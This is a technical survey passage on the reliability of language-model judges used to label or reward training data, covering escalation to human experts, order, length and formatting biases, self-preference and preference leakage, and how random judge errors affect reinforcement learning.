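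For factual questions, a judge can look for evidence before an item goes to a human. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), Badshah, Emami and Sajjad have an uncertain judge search the web and try again, and leave the item for human review only if the judge is still uncertain. With a 20% error target, this raised one small judge's share of accepted verdicts on a set of search questions from 7% to 82%. The paper's proof covers only thresholds fixed in advance. A developer who searches the calibration set for the best pair of thresholds needs a stricter correction, which the paper reports separately.

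### Expert disagreement and judge ignorance

A judge's low confidence score doesn't show whether an expert can help. When Jung and colleagues collected several human opinions on each pair, the majority choice had 90% of the votes on pairs the judges accepted, but only 82% on pairs they declined. Some of the judges' doubt therefore reflected disagreement among people. Where experts disagree, as physicians did on more than a fifth of HealthBench items, one more label mostly adds another opinion rather than settling the answer.

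Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates this disagreement (aleatoric uncertainty) from the judge's ignorance of what experts would say (epistemic uncertainty). The judge predicts how expert verdicts would divide, and a small statistical model estimates how many real labels that prediction is worth. The benefit of one more label is then

$$\Delta = \frac{G}{(\lambda+n+1)^2}$$

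where $\lambda$ is the worth of the judge's prediction in labels, $n$ is the number of expert labels the item already has, and $G$ measures how evenly the expected verdicts are spread. For two equally likely verdicts, $G$ is 0.5.

Suppose the judge predicts an even split on two items, and each prediction counts as much as five expert labels. The first item has no expert labels, and the second has ten, divided five to five. A rule based on total uncertainty would give both items the same priority because their total uncertainty is equal. But a new label has a value of 0.014 (0.5/36) for the first item and only 0.002 (0.5/256) for the second, because the first might turn out to have a clear answer and the second almost certainly doesn't have one.

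Lail first tested the method on 500 imaginary three-sided dice. A GPT-5.6 model, acting as the judge, read a description of each die and predicted how often each side would come up. The estimate of the judge's ignorance had a correlation of 0.66 with its true error and only 0.08 with the true spread of the rolls, so the method separated ignorance from the randomness of the rolls, as intended. The judge's stated confidence was useless, averaging 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information about the die's bias and 15 when the description was informative enough for almost perfect predictions.

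The second test used ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs with 100 human labels each. Lail revealed up to ten labels per item, bought more for the tenth of items that each rule ranked highest, and measured how much closer the estimates came to the real division of opinion:

| Rule for choosing items | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Judge's ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels first | 14.3 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
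| Total uncertainty | 8.2 |

Choosing items to escalate by total uncertainty, the obvious rule, did no better than choosing at random. Choosing by ignorance removed 83% more error, but labelling the items with the fewest labels did about as well. This is because the judge's predictions were worth roughly five labels on nearly every item, so the ranking by ignorance mostly followed the label counts. The result is also somewhat tentative, because Lail compared seven rules and the lead of the one planned as the main test, which scored 12.7, could have been due to chance.

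This limits the method's usefulness for a fresh batch of generated data. No item has any labels yet, so label counts can't distinguish between items, and when the evidence is equal, ranking by ignorance gives nearly the same order as ranking by total uncertainty. The method would have an advantage only if it could identify which items are unfamiliar to the judge, and Lail demonstrated that only with dice.

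When experts disagree, there are remedies other than labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverging Preferences* that most disagreements between annotators came from causes such as underspecified tasks and differences in response style, not from random mistakes. If the task is underspecified, a clearer question can resolve the disagreement, as it might have done for the citation judges. If people prefer different styles, recording the split is more honest than forcing a winner.

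### Dropping contested items or labelling them

The easiest way to handle an uncertain verdict is to drop the item. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) does this when a language model compares two stretches of traffic. If the model answers that it isn't confident, the pair stays out of the training data. This removes some wrong labels, but it also changes what a model learns from the data. If Leung's team had dropped every split decision, it would have lost 42% of its relevance labels and 18% of its support labels. Many of the lost relevance labels would have been for pages that are on the right topic but contradict the claim, which are the cases a citation judge most needs to learn.

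Dropping contested items from the test data as well would hide the damage, because classifiers look better on data where annotators agree, as shown by Leonardelli and colleagues (cited in *When LLMs Disagree*, 2025). Checking a sample of the items that would be dropped can limit the problem. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) kept the labels that a panel of judges confirmed, then had a person review 500 of the others so that the final collection would stay close to the original mix.

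*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) combined dropping doubtful pairs with human labelling and measured the effect on a trained model. GPT-4o first chose the better answer in each pair, and the team trained a reward model on those choices. Pairs on which the reward model contradicted GPT-4o's label were likely to be mislabelled. The team automatically reversed the most extreme of these labels and used human labels for the next most suspicious ones. It left doubtful pairs in the middle out of the next round of training and repeated each human label four times to give it more weight.

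After five rounds on HH-RLHF, a dataset of chat preferences, the reward model's accuracy on test pairs was as follows:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Start | 75.0% |
| Dropping doubtful pairs, no human labels | 75.7% |
| Human labels, no dropping or repetition | 75.8% |
| Human labels with dropping and repetition | 87.7% |

Neither dropping pairs nor adding human labels achieved much alone. Without human labels, the reward model could only relearn GPT-4o's judgments. The few human labels had little effect among the many wrong ones unless they were combined with dropping and repetition. The final reward model relabelled the whole dataset, which restored the contested pairs that had been dropped and gave them better labels.

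Replacing GPT-4o's labels with human ones on 6% of the dataset produced a better chatbot than using GPT-4o's labels alone. The model trained on the corrected data beat the model it started from in 58.1% of comparisons, against 49.2% with GPT-4o's labels and 52.5% when the same number of human labels went to random pairs. Random labelling helps little because GPT-4o was already right on about three-quarters of pairs, so checking a random 6% corrects only about 1.5% of the data. The model also did better than one trained entirely on human labels (55.7%), but Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the comparisons, so that smaller gap may partly reflect its biases.

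*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) similarly focuses relabelling on pairs like those its reward model gets wrong or scores with low confidence. Reinforcement learning rarely leaves time to wait for a person, so *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* sends uncertain cases to a slower, stronger judge instead.

### Errors that never reach an expert

All these methods rely on signs of doubt, so they miss a judge's confident errors. A stronger judge won't catch those errors either, because the first judge never passes them on. Even getting a second opinion on every item misses the errors that judges share, as happened with Kohli's panel. All eight judges in the citation benchmark were stricter about relevance than the reviewed labels, accepting between 43% and 72% of the pages rather than 79%.

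The reviewer in that benchmark confirmed all 870 unanimous decisions. If those checks were independent, the error rate on such decisions is probably below 0.4%. But the reviewer was checking verdicts that six judges had already agreed on, and an answer that looks settled is easy to approve. A reviewer who labelled a random sample of these items without seeing the verdicts would provide stronger evidence.

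A randomly drawn calibration set contains some of the judge's confident errors, which labels on escalated items can't reveal. In the threshold example, 20 of the 200 accepted verdicts contradicted the human majority, and it takes little effort to read those 20 and find out whether they have a common cause.

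## Testing judges for sensitivity to order, length and authorship

A judge's mistakes can suggest a common cause, such as a bias toward long answers, which a judge audit can test for directly. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) audited eight judges: four sizes of the open model Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2. They used LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 pairs of answers in which the worse answer is often superficially appealing.

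The order test swaps the two answers and counts how often the verdict changes. The length test adds a fixed piece of harmless padding to an answer, which should not change the verdict. The scale test changes the grading scale, for example from five points to ten, and checks whether the judge's verdicts still agree.

| | Qwen3-1.7B (weakest judge) | MiniMax releases (strongest family) |
|---|---|---|
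| Verdicts flipped by order | 32.0% | 11.7% to 14.7% |
| Effect of padding | 54.7% | about 13% |

Yang and colleagues report only that stronger judges were less sensitive to the rating scale, and give no figures. The scale still matters for a filter with a fixed cutoff. Bhushan and colleagues' filter kept only items rated 10 out of 10. Keeping only top-rated items on a five-point scale could let through far more data.

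When a judge changes its verdict after the two responses are swapped, at least one of the verdicts is wrong. A judge that does this on 14.7% of pairs must therefore be wrong at least 7% of the time, averaged over the two orders. Swapping doesn't detect errors that the judge makes in both orders, and these can be the majority. Qwen3-1.7B was wrong on 54% of LLMBar's pairs, and its changed verdicts could account for only about 16 of those 54 percentage points.

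Some flips may also be noise. When Yang and colleagues put the same question to a MiniMax judge several times, with more randomness than in their main tests, its errors had a correlation of about 0.7 between repeats. The judges they tested were at most 90% accurate, and at that accuracy, this correlation implies that at least 5% of verdicts would change without a swap. An auditor should therefore repeat some pairs in the original order to see how many more verdicts change when the order is swapped.

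More accurate judges flipped less often, with a correlation of −0.957, but that figure is based on only eight judges from two families and one dataset. Part of the correlation is also arithmetic, since every flip includes a wrong verdict. M2.7, the latest of the four releases tested in its family, had the family's highest flip rate, so newer releases may not be steadier, although the differences between releases are small enough to be chance.

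### Flips without a favourite position

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) seems to contradict these results. Soumik showed five judges two identical answers and measured position bias as the share of verdicts for the first position minus the share for the second. No judge's score exceeded 0.04, and Soumik calls the bias negligible.

A judge that calls identical answers a tie can still change its verdict when the order of a real pair is swapped, and flips in opposite directions cancel out in a net score. On real pairs from MT-Bench, GPT-4o called a tie 4% of the time when it saw each pair in only one order. When Soumik asked in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as ties, the figure rose to 21%. So GPT-4o changed its verdict on roughly one pair in six, even though it had no favourite position. For training data, the flip rate is more useful than the net score because each flip is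 a pair whose label depended on which answer came first.

Soumik advises against swapping on data like LLMBar, where it lowered every judge's agreement with the labels by 1.5 to 11 points. That advice suits a benchmark that counts a tie as wrong, but a developer building preference pairs can drop the ties. GPT-4o was right on 73.4% of LLMBar pairs in one order, but on only 62.3% with the swap. If it was equally accurate in both orders and never called a tie itself, it would be right in both orders on 62% of pairs, right in one on 22% and wrong in both on 16%. Dropping the 22% where the two orders disagree would leave 78% of the pairs, and 80% of their labels would be right, up from 73%.

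### Generating the tests automatically

A simple program can swap the order of answers or add padding, but paraphrasing takes a person or a language model, and the rewriting may accidentally make the answer better or worse. The Judge Reliability Harness, an open-source tool from the RAND Corporation, uses language models both to rewrite answers and to check the rewrites. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) started with answers whose labels were known and had GPT-4o mini produce variants of each. Most variants should not change the verdict: a paraphrase, a longer version, a shorter version, and copies with extra blank lines, spaces or indentation. The "label flip" variant should change it, because it keeps the topic and structure but violates the rubric.

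The label flip is essential, because a judge that accepted everything would pass all the other tests. On FORTRESS, a benchmark of dangerous requests, four judges detected the flip only half the time on average.

Gemini 3 Pro then checked that each variant had its intended label, and a human reviewer could accept, edit or reject it. The reviewer changed nothing in three of the four benchmarks. The fourth, AgentHarm, consists of long records of AI agents at work. For these records, a planning model listed the edits needed to introduce a violation and another model made them one by one, but the reviewer still had to correct 14 of 16 records. Dev and colleagues attribute this mainly to the editing model's safety training. The automatic check was also weaker when Gemini returned a safety error, because GPT-4o mini then checked its own work.

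Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in formatting affect judges more than changes in wording do. Their evidence is thin, with only 10 to 16 items per test. The harness also compares each verdict with the expected label rather than with the judge's verdict on the original. On student essays graded on a six-point scale, the judges scored 37.5% on exact copies and between 35% and 52.5% on reformatted ones, so formatting may have done no harm there. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, they scored 68% on exact copies and 50% to 62% on reformatted ones, which is better evidence of an effect.

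### Why a fixed length penalty can be wrong

Length is harder to test than order because a longer answer is sometimes better. Soumik used two sets of pairs to separate length from quality. In 50 pairs, one answer was a model's expansion of the other, almost three times as long on average but with no added facts, so a sound judge should call a tie. In another 25, one answer was a copy of the other cut to about 40% of its length, so a sound judge should prefer the full answer.

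All five judges chose the full answer at least 88% of the time, but they differed on the expanded answers. Length bias in this table is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. The table gives it first for a plain prompt and then for a "combined" remedy, which asks the judge for scores on five criteria and step-by-step reasoning, and runs it with the answers in both orders.

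| Judge | Length bias, plain | Length bias, combined | Agreement with people, plain | Agreement with people, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 65.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 65.0% | 65.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 58.0% | 69.5% |

Because judges tend to score long answers higher, a developer might subtract a fixed penalty for length. If the penalty shifted every score in the "plain" column by 0.3, it would remove most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias but push Claude's from −0.12 to −0.42. Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, which chance could explain, but Claude showed no preference for length to correct. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports a similar split, with length bias in three judges and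 none in a fourth, Skywork.

Length bias also depends on the prompt. Claude and GPT-4o both favoured longer answers under the combined remedy, which an audit with the plain prompt would have missed. The remedy brought Claude's and Gemini Flash's verdicts much closer to people's, but it also shifted both judges' preferences towards longer answers. Soumik compared nine remedies and found none that reduced length bias in every judge. A developer who picks a prompt by its agreement with human labels should therefore repeat the length test with that prompt, particularly before reinforcement learning, where the policy can learn to write longer answers for reward.

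Formatting had a larger effect than length. Soumik showed the judges the same content as plain prose and in markdown, with headings, bullets and bold type. Four of the five judges strongly favoured markdown, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76, and GPT-4o scored +0.10. Two people (one of them Soumik) preferred markdown on only 57% of 30 pairs, while those four judges chose it on 73% to 97%, so readability may not fully explain the judges' preference. Models format their answers differently, so a judge that prefers certain formatting can favour a particular model's answers even without information about which model wrote them.

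### How a judge's tastes get into another model

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, showed that this favouritism extends to models trained on the judge's writing. They define three relations between the judge and the model that writes the training data. The two can be the same model, one can inherit from the other through further training or by learning from its output, or they can belong to the same family, like two versions of GPT.

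In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained separate copies of two "student" models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on each set of answers. They started from versions of the students without instruction training, because that training might have included another model's text. The students then answered questions from two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and the three large models judged which student had answered better.

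Here is how two judges rated the same pair of Mistral students on AlpacaEval:

| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Each judge gave its own student the higher win rate, 55.1% for GPT-4o's student and 63.2% for Gemini's. The preference leakage score measures how far a student's win rate under its own judge exceeds its average under both judges, as a fraction of that average. GPT-4o's student averages 45.95%, so its excess is (55.1 − 45.95) / 45.95, or 19.9%. Gemini's student averages 54.05%, so its excess is (63.2 − 54.05) / 54.05, or 16.9%. The score is the mean of the two, 18.4%.

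Averaged over both benchmarks, the scores were:

| Pair of judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues describe this as strong bias in most pairs of judges, but every large score involves Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama hardly differed over which of their students was better. One biased judge is enough to raise a pair's score, and the score doesn't identify which judge is biased. When three people compared the students' answers to 100 questions, Gemini turned out to favour its student most and Llama least. The results show that leakage can be large, but not that every judge has it.

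For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, Li and colleagues also varied the relation between the judge and the writer of the data:

| Relation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance test, a student trained on the judge's text wrote the training data for a new student. The bias was almost as strong after this extra step. It was much weaker, with a score of 5.2%, in a different test where the students learned by DPO from the judge's choices between two answers instead of imitating its text.

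Style and format accounted for much of the effect. The score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the GPT-4o and Gemini students' answers to neutralise their style, and to 9.8% when the format was neutralised. The judges could not recognise their students' answers when asked, but a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. That explains why a warning in the prompt didn't help, since the judge was reacting to features it could not connect with an author. In a separate test on human-labelled pairs, using a held-out set to adjust GPT-4's verdicts cut a measure of the bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

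### One family as writer and filter

These results matter for any pipeline in which one model family both writes and filters the training data, as GLM-5.2 did for the agent records described earlier. If all the candidates come from one model, favouritism can let more bad items pass, though it can't change the mix of authors. The judge's false-positive rate on that model's output, measured against human labels, would reveal this.

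If the candidates come from several models, a judge's favouritism also changes which model's writing the next model imitates. In the Mistral example, replacing GPT-4o with Gemini as the judge would raise the share of "chosen" answers written by Gemini's student from 45% to 63%. A later evaluation using a judge from the same family could then show an improvement that people would not see, because the model had learned the style that the judge scores highly.

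Leakage, a judge's bias towards models trained on text from its own model family, may not appear everywhere. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) tested for it in two small models trained as dental hygiene coaches on text from Claude. If Claude Sonnet 5.5 favoured such models, its scores should have risen relative to GPT-6.1 Sol's as the Claude-written training data grew from 1,000 examples to the full set. No measure showed this in both models. However, the test could detect only growth in the bias, so it would have missed any that 1,000 examples had already produced, and Li and colleagues found no minimum amount of synthetic data below which leakage disappeared.

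### Earned and unearned self-preference

A judge may also favour its own answers because they are better. Comparing its rankings with those of other judges can't rule this out, because the other judges can be wrong too. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), for example, every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than the other judges ranked them, by 1.22 places on average.

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how such a comparison can mislead. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B answered the same questions. Qwen gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3%, while Llama gave them 50.0%, which would suggest that Qwen overrated its own answers. But a panel of three unrelated models gave them 54.5%, which suggests that Qwen slightly underrated them. The panel is a rough standard, since it agreed with people on only 74% of a sample of 100 pairs.

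Questions with known answers provide a better standard. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, factual and programming questions, and compared pairs in which exactly one answer was right. On the mathematics problems, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, that answer was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still chose it 86% of the time.

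Both figures can be true because Qwen's own answer was rarely the wrong one. They imply that, out of 100 such pairs, its answer was right in about 96, and it chose its own wrong answer in three or four of the rest. A developer who filters easy questions might accept that error rate. The 86% figure matters far more on questions hard enough that the judge often answers them wrongly.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, put the two kinds of self-preference into one equation. Write $a$ for the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is the better one. Earned self-preference, $e$, is how often the judge picks its own answer in those cases. Unearned self-preference, $u$, is how often it picks its own answer when the other one is better. Then

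$$\text{net bias} = (1-a)\,u - a\,(1-e)$$

The first term is the credit the judge gives itself wrongly, and the second is the credit it wrongly withholds from itself. Take $a = 0.8$, $u = 0.5$ and $e = 0.9$. The net bias is 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.1, or +0.02. In 100 comparisons, that looks like this:

| | Judge picks its own answer | Judge picks the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer better (80) | 72 | 8 |
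| Own answer worse (20) | 10 | 10 |

The judge picks its own answer 82 times, close to the 80 times that answer is better, but 18 of its verdicts are wrong. On the 20 pairs where its own answer is worse, it picks the better answer only half the time. If these verdicts became preference data, ten pairs would train a model towards the judge's own worse answer.

The equation also shows how two findings that appear to conflict can both be true. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that larger judges had less bias. The gap from the panel was 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter one. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that stronger models favored their own wrong answers more, at least in mathematics and factual questions. The gap from the panel is a net bias, so it can shrink as a model improves just because the model has fewer wrong answers to favor.

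### How much is due to authorship

A judge may prefer its own wrong answer for reasons unrelated to authorship. If it got a question wrong, it probably can't tell which answer is right, so it might choose any plausible wrong answer. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Only the difference between how often the judge chose its own wrong answer and how often it chose the other model's counts as favouritism.

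Across 16 models and nine datasets, this control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The average hides a pattern within the Qwen2.5 family, shown here for the factual questions of MMLU:

| Judge | Picks its own wrong answer | Picks another model's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9% | 51.1% | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8% | 42.5% | 10.3 |
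| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.0% | 47.1% | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.6% | 50.5% | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |

The part of self-preference due to authorship grew with the size of the judge. The largest judge got only 50 questions wrong, so its figure is imprecise. Llama 3.3 70B showed a similar difference on MMLU (23.3 points) but none in mathematics. Today's judges are far stronger than any of these models, so authorship may explain more than a tenth of their self-preference.

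For a training pipeline, the split matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Giving Qwen2.5-72B another model's answers to judge would remove the 19 points, but the model would still choose a wrong answer over a right one 43% of the time. Step-by-step reasoning might reduce that rate. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it made judges less likely to favor their own wrong answers, but Roytburg and colleagues got mixed results when they applied their control, and some Qwen models became more biased.

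Sometimes the bias comes from a label. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges score models' selections on a task with no right answer. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know whose selections they were scoring. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labeling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. Removing model names and similar hints from the judge's input is an easy precaution, but it can't remove the stylistic traces that Li and colleagues found.

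### Choosing a judge by its ancestry

A developer with some human labels can measure a judge's favouritism towards related models in its own pipeline. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, calculates how much more often a judge prefers a related model's answers than people do, then subtracts the same excess for six unrelated judges. Suppose people prefer the related model's answers 50% of the time, the judge 60% and the unrelated judges 54%. The judge's excess is 10 points, but the unrelated judges show 4 points of excess too, which leaves 6 attributable to the relation. The measure was positive for most of the related pairs in the benchmark.

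The alternative is to keep related models apart. *CoEval* (2026), a system for ranking models, drops any judge made by the same company as the model under test. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) describes a ranking system trained on one judge's scores and evaluated by an independent judge. A smaller model trained from the system's main model did much better than the main model under the independent judge, perhaps because the main model had learned the first judge's quirks, a problem that evaluation by the first judge might have hidden.

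A company's name, however, doesn't reliably show which models are related. In Li and colleagues' tests, inheritance produced almost as much bias as using the same model, and far more than belonging to the same model family. Inheritance often occurs between models from different organisations. For example, Vicuna and Alpaca, two early open models, learned from the output of OpenAI's models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that LLaVA-1.5, a model that handles images and text, tended to favour later models that reused parts of its training pipeline. Excluding judges by company would miss such links, so a developer also needs to know whose text each model learned from, which many companies don't disclose.

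## How much random judge error reinforcement learning tolerates

The harm a judge's errors do in reinforcement learning depends on their pattern, and the simplest pattern is random error. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) studied random errors in *Rate or Fate?* In their analysis, the direction of learning depends only on Youden's J. Errors slow learning when J is above zero, but training makes the model worse when J is below zero.

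The analysis assumes that a judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. All right answers have the same chance of acceptance, and all wrong answers share a different chance, regardless of length or fluency. The audits described earlier show that real judges break this assumption, and consistent errors on one kind of question can do harm that doesn't show up in the overall J.

### Why J sets the direction

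Suppose the policy writes many answers to one prompt, and the judge gives each a reward $r$ of 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). As before, $q_1$ is the judge's sensitivity, $q_0$ its specificity and $p$ its pass rate, which is also the mean reward. With $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the rewards, the original GRPO formula gives each answer this advantage:

$$A = \frac{r-p}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

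A good answer earns $q_1$ on average, so its average advantage is $(q_1-p)/\sigma$. A bad answer earns the false-positive rate, $1-q_0$, so its average advantage is $(1-q_0-p)/\sigma$. In the difference between the two, the mean cancels out:

$$\frac{q_1-p}{\sigma}-\frac{1-q_0-p}{\sigma}=\frac{q_1+q_0-1}{\sigma}=\frac{J}{\sigma}$$

Training makes good answers more probable and bad ones less probable if this gap is positive, and does the opposite if it is negative.

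The judge in the running example has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.3, so its J is 0.6. On a prompt that the policy answers correctly 60% of the time, it compares with a perfect judge like this:

| | Perfect judge | Example judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Standard deviation | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Average advantage of a good answer | +0.82 | +0.51 |
| Average advantage of a bad answer | −1.22 | −0.76 |
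| Gap | 2.04 | 1.27 |

The errors shrink the gap to 62% of its full size, and they shrink it more on a harder prompt. If only 10% of the answers are right, the gap falls from 3.33 to 1.25, or 38% of its full size. Three-quarters of the answers the judge accepts are then wrong. Training still moves in the right direction, because a right answer is three times as likely as a wrong one to earn the reward.

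Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. Unit tests supplied the true verdict on each program, and they reversed some verdicts at random to imitate judges with different error rates. They trained the model five times at each error rate, with two passes through the data each time. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

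| J | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicts the direction of the change in performance well. Training with a judge only slightly worse than chance almost eliminated the model's ability to solve the problems.

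Of the two imitation judges with a J of 0.3, the strict one, which never accepted a wrong program, did better than the lenient one, which never rejected a right program. Rad and colleagues link this to their theory's long-run prediction, but that prediction favours the lenient judge. The formula for the gap explains the result better. On a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, the strict judge rarely gives a reward, so the standard deviation of its rewards is small (0.19) and the gap is 1.55. The lenient judge's standard deviation is 0.44 and its gap is 0.68. The order reverses on problems that the model usually solves, so strictness should help most early in training, when most answers are wrong.

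### Whether more training makes up for the errors

In theory, any J above zero eventually leads to full accuracy on prompts that the policy sometimes answers correctly. Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed. The estimate holds for versions of GRPO that only subtract the mean reward, such as Olmo 3's, because judge errors then multiply the average update by J.

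Dividing by the standard deviation makes the judge's errors slow training more in its later stages. According to the paper's formulas, cutting the share of wrong answers to a tenth takes about three times as many steps with a perfect judge, but ten times as many with a judge that sometimes rejects right answers.

The experiment was too short to show whether the noisy runs would catch up. With a J of 0.7, the model had gained 5.8 points by the end of training, compared with 8.0 with error-free rewards. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) tested whether extra computing power closes such a gap, using two small Qwen2.5 models and school mathematics problems. The gap persisted as the number of answers per prompt grew, but extra answers only reduce random variation and don't enlarge the expected signal, so this isn't quite a test of longer training.

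Many developers also penalise the policy for moving away from the model it started as (a KL penalty). Judge errors don't change the strength of this penalty, but the rewards have less effect as J falls, so the policy settles at a lower accuracy. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that with this penalty, the final accuracy is strictly lower under a judge that makes errors than with error-free rewards.

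The size of the loss is easy to calculate when the algorithm only subtracts the mean. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the starting odds of a right answer by $e^{J/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If training with a perfect judge would raise the policy from 50% right to 95%, training with a judge whose J is 0.6 would raise it to only 85%, no matter how long it ran.

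### Flipping a whole group of rewards

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied how the arrangement of random errors affects training. They used MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with three unit tests each, with 374 problems for training and 90 for validation. The policy wrote 16 programs per problem, and the reward was the share of tests that a program passed. The team flipped passes to failures and failures to passes in four ways:

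- each test result separately
- all three results of one program together
- one test's results for all 16 programs together
- every result in the group together

They redrew the errors each time a problem came up. Most runs flipped whole groups, using Qwen3 8B and three to six random seeds for each noise level. The scores below are the average share of tests passed at two fixed points late in training, measured with the real tests and no added noise.

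| Groups flipped | Score | Difference from clean training, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | |
| 5% | 0.882 | −0.8 (−4.3 to +2.7) |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |

Average scores stayed within 1 point of the clean baseline at every tested noise level up to 20%. But the intervals include losses of nearly 3 points at 20% noise and more than 4 at 5%. They reflect only variation between seeds on the same 90 problems, so the uncertainty about new problems is greater.

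The group of four answers in the first section shows why the model can still learn. Its rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 gave advantages of +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. Flipping the whole group changes the rewards to 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which reverses the sign of each advantage but keeps its size, giving −0.5, 0, 0 and +0.5.

If the team flips 20% of groups, four encounters in five push the policy the right way and one pushes it back equally hard. The average push is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6 of the clean one. In general it is one minus twice the noise rate, which is J for a judge with equal error rates, so the expected signal points the right way at any noise rate below 50%. (This arithmetic ignores clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can move the policy, and a fixed penalty of −0.25 for responses without a code block, which the team never flipped.)

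Real judges rarely err like this. A judge that marks answers one by one can wrongly reject a single program and accept the other 15, and scattered errors of this kind did more damage. With 10% noise, Qwen3 8B's best scores were:

| What the team flipped together | Best score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (clean training) | 0.900 |
| The whole group | 0.891 |
| One test for all programs | 0.893 |
| All results of one program | 0.864 |
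| Single results | 0.854 |

Another model, GLM4 9B, showed a similar pattern. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain.

Groups in which every program is right probably explain part of the difference. Flipping every verdict in such a group leaves 16 identical rewards, so every advantage is zero. If each program separately has a 10% chance of a wrong verdict, 81% of these groups will contain at least one. When only one program is rejected, it gets an advantage of about −3.8, although it is as good as the others. The effects of these errors cancel out on average, but they make training noisier, and all-correct groups become more common as the policy improves. The tolerance of 20% noise therefore comes from an unusually mild kind of error. For a judge that scores each answer separately, the results for 10% scattered noise are a better guide.

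Tolerance also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues that flipped the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 75.9% without noise. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when the rewards on 30% of questions were wrong, although the resulting J of 0.4 should, in theory, only slow learning.

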